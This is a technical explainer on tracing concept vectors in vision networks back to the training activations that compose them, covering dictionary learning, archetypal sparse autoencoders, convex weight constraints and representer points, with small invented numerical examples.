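# Tracing concept vectors in neural networks to training samples through weighted combinations of activations

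## What is a concept vector, and what does it mean to trace one to training samples?

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent one nameable thing, such as "rabbit ear" or "stripes", inside a neural network. They compute it after training, from recordings of the network's internal state as it processes real images or text. Some methods also let them calculate how much each recording contributed to the vector. Tracing a concept vector to training samples means following those contributions back to particular images and to places within them. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, and most of it so far concerns vision models.

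### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. In a vision transformer, a common design for large vision models, the first step cuts the image into square patches and gives each patch its own vector, which every later layer updates. Each vector that a layer produces is an *activation*. A frequent test case is DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied a version that produces 261 activations per image, each 768 numbers long. Of the 261, 256 belong to patches and five belong to extra tokens that have no particular position in the picture. A language model has the same structure, but with tokens of text (words or fragments of words) instead of patches.

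The recorded activations, stacked as rows, form the *activation matrix*, $A$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, ran DINOv2 over ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, the 14 × 14 patches per image produced more than 250 million rows. For tracing, each row also needs a label with its image and position, so that a person can look up the patch it came from.

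The obvious place to look for concepts would be the individual numbers in an activation, the neurons. That mostly fails. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and a layer with 768 neurons could in any case hold only 768 concepts. Directions are far more plentiful. At most 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks store their concepts this way. As Fel and colleagues formulate it, an activation $a$ satisfies the hypothesis if

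$$a = zD = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_k d_k$$

where the concept directions $d_1, \dots, d_k$ have length one and three conditions hold: there are many more directions than dimensions ($k \gg d$), no two directions overlap by more than a small amount ($|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon$), and only a few of the coefficients in $z$ differ from zero.

The dot product of $a$ with the "rabbit ear" direction equals the rabbit-ear coefficient plus an error from each other concept present. Each error is at most $\varepsilon$ times that concept's coefficient, so if few concepts are present and $\varepsilon$ is small, the total error is small and the direction works as a detector for rabbit ears.

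There are reasons to be cautious about the hypothesis. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set of directions can meet all three conditions without any of them meaning anything to a person. It also compares the usual quality measures for such sets with a score for how well a language model can predict, from a verbal description of a concept, which patches will activate it. The usual measures correlated neither with one another nor with that score. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found the directions more bunched together than the hypothesis predicts, and they suggest that a concept may be a bounded region around some typical activations rather than a single direction. So a concept vector is only a candidate for a concept, and a name like "rabbit ear" is someone's guess at what a mathematically defined direction in the recordings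 stands for.

### Concepts from a person's examples, and concepts from the data

An analyst can choose the concept in advance. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the analyst gathers example images of a concept, such as stripes. Some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The concept's vector, called a concept activation vector, is the direction that best separates these examples from random images. With this method, the analyst learns only about the concepts she thinks to test.

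The alternative is to discover concepts without labels and let a person name them afterwards. Methods for this looked fairly unrelated until Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they all solve one problem under different rules. The problem is dictionary learning: find a set of vectors from which one can approximately rebuild every recorded activation. In symbols,

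$$A \approx ZD, \quad \text{with } Z \text{ and } D \text{ chosen to minimise } \|A - ZD\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared errors over all entries of the matrix. $D$ is the *dictionary*. It has $k$ rows, and each row is one concept vector, or *atom*. $Z$ holds the *codes*, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount of atom $j$ in activation $i$. Nobody supplies either matrix beforehand; both come out of the fit.

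| Method | Rule for the codes $Z$ | Rule for the dictionary $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | one 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | rows perpendicular and of length one |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | computed from $A$ by a small network; few non-zero entries per row | none |

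These rules determine what kinds of concepts each method finds. K-means sorts the activations into clusters and represents each activation by its cluster's average, so a patch that shows both an ear and some grass has to count as one or the other. PCA reconstructs the activations more accurately than any other method with the same number of atoms, but it finds the directions along which the data vary most. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may miss if every picture in the set has one, because the head then contributes no variation. NMF can only add atoms together, so its atoms tend to represent parts of things.

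The same paper measured the trade-off on three networks, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. On ResNet50, an older image classifier, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. None of PCA's codes were zero, compared with 44% of NMF's and 95% of k-means's. NMF was thus only slightly less accurate than PCA, and its codes are sparse enough that a person has some chance of reading them, but it can only be used when the activations contain no negative numbers.

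For hundreds of millions of activations, researchers have mostly used the *sparse autoencoder*. Its encoder computes the codes for an activation in one step, $z = \sigma(aE + b)$, where $E$ is a matrix, $b$ is a vector of offsets and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. Its decoder multiplies the codes by the dictionary $D$ to get the reconstruction $zD$. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ together, on a small batch of activations at a time, until the reconstructions are close to the originals. The encoder avoids the separate optimisation problem that classical sparse coding has to solve for each activation. However, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the encoder's codes may be worse than the best available.

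The reconstruction error looks tolerable. When Fel and colleagues ran tests for the archetypal SAE on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, an SAE that keeps only the largest codes explained 89.5% of the variance, compared with 67.4% for a version of NMF that allows negative activations.

Good reconstruction does not show which dictionary is right. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Fel and colleagues extracted 32,000 atoms from DINOv2, and anyone who studies one will want to know where it came from.

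### What a concept vector is made of

The factorisation $A \approx ZD$ leaves that question open. To answer it, the dictionary needs a factorisation of its own:

$$D = WA, \quad \text{or for a single atom} \quad d_j = w_{j1} a_1 + w_{j2} a_2 + \dots + w_{jn} a_n.$$

$W$ has one row per concept and one column per recorded activation, and its entries are the *sample weights*. Substituting $WA$ for the concept vectors in the first formula gives $A \approx ZWA$, which approximates each activation as a weighted combination of concept vectors that are themselves weighted combinations of the recorded activations.

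Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman proposed the idea in 1994, before it was used on neural networks, under the name archetypal analysis. According to *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025), it grew out of simulations of ozone in the lower atmosphere that ran so slowly that researchers could use only a few days' worth of data, and had to find days that represented the rest. In archetypal analysis, every data point is approximately a mixture of a few archetypes, and every archetype is a mixture of data points. Both sets of weights are non-negative and add up to one.

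The survey illustrates this with handwritten nines, for which the method found three archetypes: a narrow upright nine, a narrow sloping one and a wide upright one. One matrix records how closely each nine resembles each archetype. The other records which nines make up the narrow sloping archetype, and in what proportions. Archetypal SAEs apply the requirement on archetypes to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

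Codes and sample weights are easy to confuse, since both connect concepts with samples. The codes in $Z$ show where a concept appears in the data and how strongly, while the sample weights in $W$ show how much each sample contributes to the concept vector. Papers commonly illustrate a concept with the image crops that have the largest codes, as Fel and colleagues do for the three most important concepts for ImageNet's "rabbit" class. But a crop can have the largest code without having contributed to the vector. One can also compute codes for a photograph taken after the dictionary was finished, even though that photograph has no column in $W$.

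### A trace for "rabbit ear"

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 768, and a method returned the sample weights below for one atom, which a person then named "rabbit ear". All the entries are invented.

| Image | Patch (row, column) | Activation | Sample weight (from $W$) | Code (from $Z$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown rabbit in grass | 3, 9 | (5, 2) | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| white rabbit in a hutch | 2, 6 | (4, 4) | 0.30 | 1.01 |
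| hare in a field | 5, 11 | (6, 1) | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| donkey at a fence | 1, 4 | (2, 8) | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| close-up of a rabbit | 8, 8 | (9.2, 6) | 0 | 2.00 |

The atom is the weighted sum of the activations:

$$0.40\,(5, 2) + 0.30\,(4, 4) + 0.20\,(6, 1) + 0.10\,(2, 8) = (4.6,\ 3.0).$$

The trace is the list of images, patch positions and sample weights in the first four rows. The codes in the last column are calculated as if this atom were the only one in the dictionary, so each code is the number that scales (4.6, 3.0) to be as close as possible to the corresponding activation.

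The close-up has by far the highest code, since its activation is exactly twice the atom, so it would come first in a gallery of the largest codes. The trace omits it because it had no part in making the atom. The donkey's ears have a tenth of the weight, which suggests that "long upright ear" would have been the better name. The donkey also contributes more to the vector than its weight implies, because its activation is large in the second position, where it supplies 0.8 of the 3.0, more than a quarter.

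A real trace could have thousands of entries. It is also not unique if the weights are unrestricted. Because $A$ has 250 million rows and only 768 columns, infinitely many matrices $W$ produce the same dictionary, and each would trace the concepts to different pictures.

### Whose training samples?

Each of these vectors comes from two rounds of training. First, researchers train the network. Later, researchers (often a different group) keep the network fixed, run images they choose through it, and fit a dictionary to the activations. "Training samples" can mean the data from either round, but the columns of $W$ always correspond to data from the second.

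Sometimes the two sets are roughly the same. The ResNet50 behind the "rabbit" gallery was trained on ImageNet, and the gallery's crops also come from ImageNet. But the examples behind the kind of vector Kim and colleagues compute can be photographs that were never used to train the network.

DINOv2 falls in between. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) lists 142,109,386 training images. Both 2025 dictionaries are based on the ImageNet-1K photographs, which number about 1.28 million, less than 1% of that total. Oquab and colleagues used the ImageNet-1K training pictures as search queries to find some 41 million similar images in a crawl of the web, and added those images instead of the pictures themselves. They also included all of ImageNet-22k, the parent collection, so many of the same photographs probably entered the training set that way. They trained the 768-number version of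 DINOv2 to imitate a larger DINOv2 model.

A large sample weight on an ImageNet hare therefore means that the dictionary relies heavily on that image's activations to build its "rabbit ear" atom. The network itself may have become sensitive to ears mainly through training on web photographs whose activations were not recorded in $A$, and $W$ cannot assign weights to those photographs.

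## Which constraints make the weights readable?

Even for photographs that have a column in $W$, a concept vector does not determine the weights. If $v = w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_n a_n$ and $u_1 a_1 + \dots + u_n a_n = 0$, then the weights $w + u$ also rebuild $v$. The possible choices of $u$ form a space of dimension $n - \operatorname{rank}(A)$, where the rank is the number of independent directions among the activations. For the version of DINOv2 whose activations have 768 numbers, the rank is at most 768, so 250 million activations leave at least 249,999,232 independent ways to change the weights without changing the vector.

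Unconstrained weights do not explain $v$, because a person who sees only one of these expansions has no reason to trust its pictures over those in another.

### Four samples and one concept

With four samples in two dimensions, one can write down every solution. Let the activations be $a_1 = (2, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 2)$, $a_3 = (1, 1)$ and $a_4 = (3, 1)$, and let the concept vector be $v = (1, 1)$. All expansions of $v$ have the form

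$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s - 3t), \quad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s - t), \quad w_3 = s, \quad w_4 = t,$$

where $s$ and $t$ can be any numbers. There are two free numbers because $n - \operatorname{rank}(A) = 4 - 2$. Here are five of the solutions:

| Expansion of $v$ | Any negative weights? | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $a_3$ | no | 1 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2$ | no | 1 |
| $a_4 - a_1$ | yes | 0 |
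| $3a_3 - a_1 - a_2$ | yes | 1 |
| $\tfrac{1}{3}a_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}a_4$ | no | 2/3 |

Depending on the row, the concept is a copy of the third sample, an equal mix of the first two, or what the fourth sample has that the first lacks.

To make the weights readable, constraints must give each weight a clear meaning as well as make the solution unique. Adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the fitting error is enough for uniqueness (Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa, 2024, *Locality Regularized Reconstruction*), but the resulting weights can be hard to interpret. In the example, the exact expansion with the smallest sum of squares has the weights 1/17, 5/17, 3/17 and 4/17. Every sample gets some weight, and $a_3$, which is identical to the concept, gets less than $a_2$ or $a_4$. On real data, this rule would typically spread the weight over nearly all of the 250 million activations.

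### No negative weights

Negative weights let samples cancel one another. With $s = 1{,}001$ and $t = 0$, the weights on the first three samples are −500, −500 and 1,001, and the result is still $(1, 1)$. A list sorted by size would show $a_1$ and $a_2$ as major contributors, although they only undo most of what $a_3$ adds. If no weight is negative, a person can read each entry as the amount of that sample added to the result.

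The *cone* of the activations is the set of vectors that non-negative weights can build. In the example, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The constraint rules out $a_4 - a_1$ but still allows $a_4$ a weight of up to one third.

### Weights that add up to one

In the example the four weights always add up to $1 - t$. Requiring a sum of one therefore sets $t$, the weight of $a_4$, to zero. This constraint is not enough without the previous one, because it permits $3a_3 - a_1 - a_2$, in which one sample would have a share of 300%. When both hold, what remains is

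$$v = \tfrac{1 - s}{2}\,a_1 + \tfrac{1 - s}{2}\,a_2 + s\,a_3, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

A weighted combination that satisfies both constraints is a *convex combination*, and the set of all convex combinations of some points is their *convex hull*. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Here it is the triangle with corners $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$. The concept lies halfway along the side from $a_1$ to $a_2$, and any positive weight on $a_4$ would move the mixture off that side.

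A weight of 0.40 now means 40% of a mixture. The weights also do not depend on the origin of the activation space. If someone adds $(10, 10)$ to every activation and to the concept, half of $a_1$ plus half of $a_2$ still gives the concept, but $a_4 - a_1$ still gives $(1, 1)$, which is no longer the concept.

The exclusion of $a_4$ depends on the length of the concept vector. If $v$ is stretched to $(1.5, 1.5)$, which has the same direction, it equals half of $a_2$ plus half of $a_4$, a valid convex combination. In general, dividing any non-zero vector in the cone by the sum of its weights moves it into the hull. For a concept that is only a direction, the sum-to-one rule therefore adds no restriction beyond non-negativity. It does fix a length, and which samples can appear in the trace depends on that length. In the archetypal SAE, as Fel and colleagues note, the atoms lie in the hull, but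 the reconstructions can lie anywhere in the cone because they multiply the atoms by non-negative codes of any size.

Convex weights were used to explain networks before the archetypal SAE. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) wrote the activation of one new input, such as a patient's record, as a convex combination of the activations of known examples. They used the last hidden layer, where the output is a linear function of the activation, so the same weights also divide the output among the examples. They took a weight near zero as a sign that the example plays no significant role. The four samples show a problem with this interpretation, since $a_3$ has a weight of 0 in one convex combination and 1 in another. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition might not be unique.

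### How many samples are enough

Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911 that if a point lies in the convex hull of a set in $d$ dimensions, it is a convex combination of at most $d + 1$ members of that set. For $d = 768$, that is at most 769 of the 250 million activations, or about three per million. A point in the cone needs at most $d$ activations.

The proof also works as a procedure. If more than $d + 1$ samples have positive weights, there are numbers $u_i$ for these samples, not all zero, with $\sum u_i a_i = 0$ and $\sum u_i = 0$, because these are only $d + 1$ equations in more than $d + 1$ unknowns. Subtracting a multiple of $u$ from the weights changes neither the concept vector nor the total weight. Some of the $u_i$ are positive, so increasing the multiple eventually brings a weight to zero. The procedure stops at the first zero, drops that sample, and repeats until $d + 1$ or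 fewer are left.

The theorem guarantees that a short list exists, but there may be several. If the starting weights are one third each on $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, shifting them in one direction leads to $a_3$ alone, and shifting them in the opposite direction leads to half of $a_1$ and half of $a_2$. Both lists are valid, and they have no sample in common.

Whether $v$ has a unique convex expansion depends on the samples that have a positive weight in at least one such expansion. The expansion is unique exactly when none of these samples is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one, negative weights included. A trace with more than 769 entries is therefore never the only one for its vector in this space. In the example, $a_3$ breaks the condition because it is the average of $a_1$ and $a_2$. Removing $a_3$ leaves only the even blend of $a_1$ and $a_2$, while removing $a_1$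 leaves only $a_3$.

One way to deal with this is to compute the smallest and largest weight each sample can have across all valid expansions. For the four samples, the weight ranges from 0 to ½ for $a_1$ and $a_2$ and from 0 to 1 for $a_3$, but it is always 0 for $a_4$, so only $a_4$'s weight is fully determined.

### Short lists

A list of 769 patches is still too long to read. An L1 penalty, the usual way to get a sparse solution (one with few non-zero weights), has no effect here. The penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the quantity that the fit minimises. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, that sum is always one, and adding a constant does not change which solution is best. *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (2026), which is about combining predictors rather than activations, calls this the "L1-simplex paradox" (the simplex is the set of all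 such weights).

Without the sum-to-one rule, the L1 penalty affects the choice of weights again, but it also favors long activations. Among all expansions of $v$ in the example, $\tfrac{1}{3}a_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}a_4$ has the lowest L1 penalty, at two thirds. It includes $a_4$ because $a_4$ is the longest activation, so a small weight on it contributes a lot to the sum.

*Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) shows that no other convex penalty would do better on the simplex. A penalty that favours sparsity should be lower when all the weight is on one sample, whichever sample that is, than when the weight is spread evenly over all samples. But the even mixture is the average of the single-sample cases, and a convex function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values. At least one single sample must therefore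 have a penalty as high as the even mixture's. This limitation matters in practice because standard methods can reliably find the best solution to convex problems, but generally not to others.

The table gives the values of several penalties for three convex expansions of $v$. A method that uses one of these penalties would select the expansion where that penalty is lowest.

| Penalty | $a_3$ alone | half $a_1$, half $a_2$ | a third each of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ |
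|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of samples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy, $-\sum w_i \log w_i$ | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Minus the sum of squares, $-\sum w_i^2$ | −1 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| One over the largest weight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Locality, $\sum w_i \|a_i - v\|^2$ | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |

Li and colleagues describe drawbacks of all the penalties that favour sparsity. Capping the number of samples requires knowing a suitable cap, and their numerical results suggest that setting it too high does harm. The entropy has an infinite slope where a weight is zero, so in practice one adds a small constant, which also has to be tuned. Using one over the largest weight as the penalty means solving a separate convex problem for every sample, which is infeasible for 250 million samples.

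Li and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Their reasoning is that $1/\sum w_i^2$ never exceeds the number of samples in the list and equals it when all the samples have the same weight. For the invented "rabbit ear" atom, with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, it is about 3.3 samples. The resulting problem is not convex, but one can instead solve a series of convex problems, each of which improves on the last solution. The final solution may be only a local optimum.

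They also consider a simpler method, fitting the weights under the two constraints alone and then deleting the small ones. The constraints already have much of the effect of an L1 penalty, and if a sparse true solution exists, the fitted weights come close to it under certain conditions. Near-duplicates undermine those conditions, because weight can move between two almost identical patches of grass with hardly any effect on the fit. Photographs contain many such patches.

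Experiments by Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a short list of examples can be enough. They limited each decomposition to $K$ examples by applying an L1 penalty to all but the $K$ largest weights. They tested a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using 100 patients as examples, and one that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,000 images. In both cases the approximation stopped improving at about five examples. However, these networks were small, and the vectors were activations of single inputs. A concept vector that summarises thousands of patches may need a longer list.

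### Nearby samples

A short list can consist of samples that look nothing like the concept. Suppose the data contained, instead of $a_3$, three samples spaced evenly around $v$ at a distance of 0.1. Minimising the number of samples would still select half of $a_1$ plus half of $a_2$, even though both are 1.4 away from $v$. If $a_1$ came from a picture frame and $a_2$ from a lawn, a person would see a frame and a lawn and have to guess what their average represents.

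The locality penalty in the last row of the table addresses this. It multiplies each weight by the squared distance between the sample and the concept. This makes it an L1 penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample, so it is not constant on the simplex. A Delaunay triangulation divides the convex hull into cells with $d + 1$ corners each (triangles, in two dimensions), so that the sphere through the corners of a cell has no other sample inside it. Mueller and colleagues show that the convex expansion with the lowest locality penalty uses only corners of the cell that contains $v$. It therefore has at most $d + 1$ samples, as in Carathéodory's theorem, and its weights are unique. If $v$ lies outside the hull, a weak enough penalty gives weights for a point close to the nearest point of the hull.

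A local expansion is also easier to shorten. If we draw $m$ samples at random in proportion to their weights and average them, the expected squared distance from $v$ is the locality penalty divided by $m$. Using nearby samples is not enough, though. When Crabbé and colleagues averaged the nearest examples without fitting weights, the approximation got worse with each example they added beyond a small number.

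The uniqueness result requires that no $d + 2$ samples lie on the same sphere, which is almost always true of unstructured data. Scaling all activations to length one, a common step when only directions matter, violates this condition by putting them all on one sphere. For any exact convex expansion, the locality penalty equals $\sum w_i \|a_i\|^2 - \|v\|^2$. If every activation has length one, this is $1 - \|v\|^2$ whatever the weights are, so the penalty, like L1, cannot favor one expansion over another.

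### Concepts that are contrasts

Some concepts are differences between two groups, such as "indoors rather than outdoors". The obvious vector for such a concept is the first group's average activation minus the second's, which gives every sample in the second group a negative weight. Non-negative weights cannot express this difference. In the example, the contrast $a_1 - a_2$ is $(2, -2)$, and non-negative weights on samples whose coordinates are all zero or more cannot produce the −2.

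If we first centre the activations by subtracting their average from each one, requiring non-negative weights no longer rules out any vector in their span. Centred activations add up to zero, so we can add the same constant to every weight until none is negative without changing the vector. Convex combinations can then point in any direction that the centred data span, though the vector may be short. The average of the four samples is $(1.5, 1)$. After centring, three quarters of $a_1$ plus one quarter of $a_4$ gives $(0.75, -0.75)$, which has the same direction as $a_1 - a_2$.

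However, this trace is misleading. It lists $a_1$ and $a_4$ but omits $a_2$, the sample that the contrast is against. In terms of the original activations, the same vector is $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}a_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}a_3$, which does not include $a_4$. The weights do not show the subtraction because it now happens in the centring step.

Real activations are far enough from centred for this to matter. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations into clusters and measured the cosine of the angle between the cluster averages. The mean cosine was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160m, a small language model. After centring, it was about zero for both. They describe the uncentred averages as lying in a narrow cone, which slightly overstates the result, since a cosine of 0.298 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. They also report that the archetypal SAE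 paper describes a standardisation step that would centre the data, but that the public code omits it. Interpreting sample weights from that code therefore requires knowing whether the activations were centred.

Without subtraction, it is also hard to remove an unwanted part from a concept. If every patch with a rabbit's ear also contains some fur, so does every mixture of those patches. *HiPACE* (2026) roughly estimates this effect for related concepts, each made up of a shared general direction and a distinctive part. The estimate assumes that the best convex approximation to one concept includes a little of the distinctive parts of all the others. With $K$ such concepts, of which $k$ are present in a sample, the resulting error is $k/K$ times the error from using the general direction alone. That is 5% of that error if 5 out of 100 concepts are present, and 50% if 5 out of 10 are. This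 heuristic depends on the assumed amount of mixing, but it suggests that convex weights work worst for small families of closely related concepts, which tend to occur together.

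## Which ordinary concept vectors are already combinations of training activations?

Most methods for finding concept vectors don't compute sample weights, so they put no constraints on them. One can still derive the weights from each method's formula. If the activations span the whole space, such weights exist for every vector, even a random one. The formulas below are useful because each one gives a particular set of weights out of the infinitely many that would produce the same vector.

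### Differences of averages

For a concept that an analyst has chosen, the simplest vector is again a difference of averages, here over $n$ concept examples and $m$ other samples:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{concept}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{other}} a_j.$$

The sample weights are $+1/n$ and $-1/m$. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average of all the samples instead. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this only multiplies the vector by $m/(n+m)$, so the direction is the same.

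The trace is the analyst's own collection of pictures. Every concept image has the same weight, so she cannot use the weights to find which of them matter most. Half of the total absolute weight is on the counterexamples, which are usually random photographs.

The choice of those random photographs considerably affects the concept vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept 60 concept images fixed and drew 30 different sets of 60 random ones. The average cosine between two of the resulting FastCAV vectors was between 0.60 and 0.83, depending on the network. For vectors from a linear support vector machine, a classifier explained below, it was between 0.22 and 0.45, partly because the fitting procedure was itself random. An analyst can make the negative half of the trace more informative by choosing the counterexamples deliberately, as Kim and colleagues do when they contrast stripes with dots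 and meshes.

These traces identify whole images but not positions within them, because Kim and colleagues join all the activations that a layer produces for an image into one long vector and give it a single sample weight. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, the joined vector has 151,296 numbers.

### Linear classifiers

Kim and colleagues originally obtained their vectors by training a linear classifier. It gives each sample a score, $s_i = v \cdot a_i + b$, which should be high for concept examples and low for the rest. The usual classifiers choose $v$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

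$$\sum_i \ell(y_i, s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v\|^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the sample's label, $\ell$ is a loss that measures how badly the score fits the label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on long vectors (L2 regularisation). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero. If $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, then

$$\sum_i \ell'(y_i, s_i)\, a_i + \lambda v = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad v = \sum_i w_i a_i \quad \text{with} \quad w_i = -\frac{\ell'(y_i, s_i)}{\lambda}.$$

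A sample thus has a large weight if a small change in its score would change its loss a lot. Choosing the loss gives the weights for each classifier:

| Classifier | Labels | Loss | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | +1 and −1 | $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i s_i)$ | $\alpha_i y_i$, with $0 \le \alpha_i \le 1/\lambda$ |
| Logistic regression | 1 and 0 | $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct label | $(y_i - p_i)/\lambda$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept |
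| Ridge regression | +1 and −1 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - s_i)^2$ | $(y_i - s_i)/\lambda$ |

The SVM's loss has no derivative at $y_i s_i = 1$, so the formula gives only a range for $\alpha_i$ there, and the fit as a whole determines the exact value. Samples with $y_i s_i$ above 1 have a weight of zero. The others are the *support vectors*.

Since the offset $b$ has no penalty, setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero shows that the weights add up to zero. In an SVM or a logistic regression, the weights are nonnegative for concept examples and nonpositive for counterexamples. The vector is therefore a multiple of the difference between a convex combination of concept examples and a convex combination of counterexamples, each of which a person could read as a mixture.

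Ridge regression also has a closed form. Without an offset, the weights are

$$w = (AA^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

The matrix $AA^\top$ contains the dot products between samples, so for 120 images it is $120 \times 120$, regardless of how many dimensions the activations have. For a very large $\lambda$, the weights approach $y_i/\lambda$. If the two groups are the same size, the vector then points in almost the same direction as the difference of means, as Schnoor and colleagues also show.

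### The same direction from different pictures

Suppose the concept is "stripes" and each activation has two numbers. Two photographs of zebras have the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a faintly striped curtain has (1, 0). The counterexamples are two blank walls at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) and a slightly creased sheet at (−1, 0). With $\lambda = 1$, the methods give these results:

| Method | Concept vector | Weight of each zebra | Weight of the curtain |
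|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (4.67, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| SVM | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | (1.04, 0) | 0.043 | 0.262 |
| Ridge regression | (0.36, 0) | −0.077 | 0.641 |

The walls have the same weights as the zebras and the sheet has the same weight as the curtain, each with the opposite sign.

All four vectors point in exactly the same direction, but only the difference of means gives the zebras as much weight as the curtain. The SVM's trace leaves the zebras out. Ridge regression gives them a negative weight in the stripes vector, because their score of 1.08 is above their label of 1 and lowering it would reduce the squared loss.

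The zebras get so little weight because the classifiers already score them well. Large weights go to samples that are ambiguous, badly fitted or wrongly labelled. The images with the highest scores are a better guide to what the network typically represents as "stripes".

Ambiguous samples can still produce a good concept vector. Walker (2024) uses them deliberately in *Concept Boundary Vectors*. He pairs activations from either side of the boundary between two concepts, scales the difference within each pair to length one, and fits a vector that aligns with these differences. He tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. Moving an activation along his vector nearly always raised the target digit's score more than moving it along the vector from an ordinary linear classifier. Tracing such a vector would lead to borderline digits, such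 as threes that the network represents much like eights.

The derivation depends on the type of penalty. An L1 penalty on $v$, which sets many of its entries to zero, leads to a different expansion. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, show that it is

$$v = \sum_i w_i \,(|v| \odot a_i),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and $w_i$ comes from the loss as before. The summands are altered copies of the activations: they are zero wherever $v$ is zero, and $v$ itself scales the remaining entries. A weight then describes only what the picture contributes through the neurons that the classifier kept.

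### When most samples are borderline

Knowing that a sample is a support vector is less informative in large layers than in the two-dimensional example, where only the curtain and the sheet were support vectors, because in large layers most samples are. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs to separate 50 concept images from 50 random ones in seven networks, using activations of 100,352 to 1,064,448 numbers. Depending on the network, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to 99.7% of the random images were support vectors.

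In a space with 100,000 dimensions, 100 activations are almost certainly linearly independent. So for any assignment of labels, some vector gives every sample a score of exactly +1 or −1 to match its label, even if the sample is mislabelled. The shortest vector that separates the groups tends to put many samples at exactly these scores, where they can have a positive $\alpha_i$. The values of $\alpha_i$ still differ, but a list of support vectors no longer shows which pictures are ambiguous.

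The same geometry makes it easy to get a meaningless vector. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a concept activation vector. They guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and testing whether the concept's measured effect on the network's output is consistent. The weights can't be used to identify a meaningless vector, because its expansion has the same form as that of a meaningful one.

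### Representer points

The output layer of an image classifier has one vector for each class. The dot product of that vector with the activation from the layer below gives the score for the class, so the vector for the class "antelope", for example, can be regarded as a concept vector. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived sample weights for these vectors, where the samples are the network's own training images.

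Their result requires an output layer with an L2 penalty, trained until the derivative is zero. Each class vector is then a weighted sum of training activations, with weights $\alpha_i$ proportional to minus the derivative of the loss, as above. It follows that the score of a new image with activation $a_t$ is

$$v \cdot a_t = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(a_i \cdot a_t).$$

*Representer points* are the training images with the largest positive or negative terms in this sum. A training image has a large term only if its weight is large and its activation is similar to the new image's.

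Most finished networks do not meet the requirement. Yeh and colleagues therefore fit a new output layer, with the penalty, to imitate the old one's outputs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the fit took less than a minute, and the correlation between the new and old outputs was almost 1.

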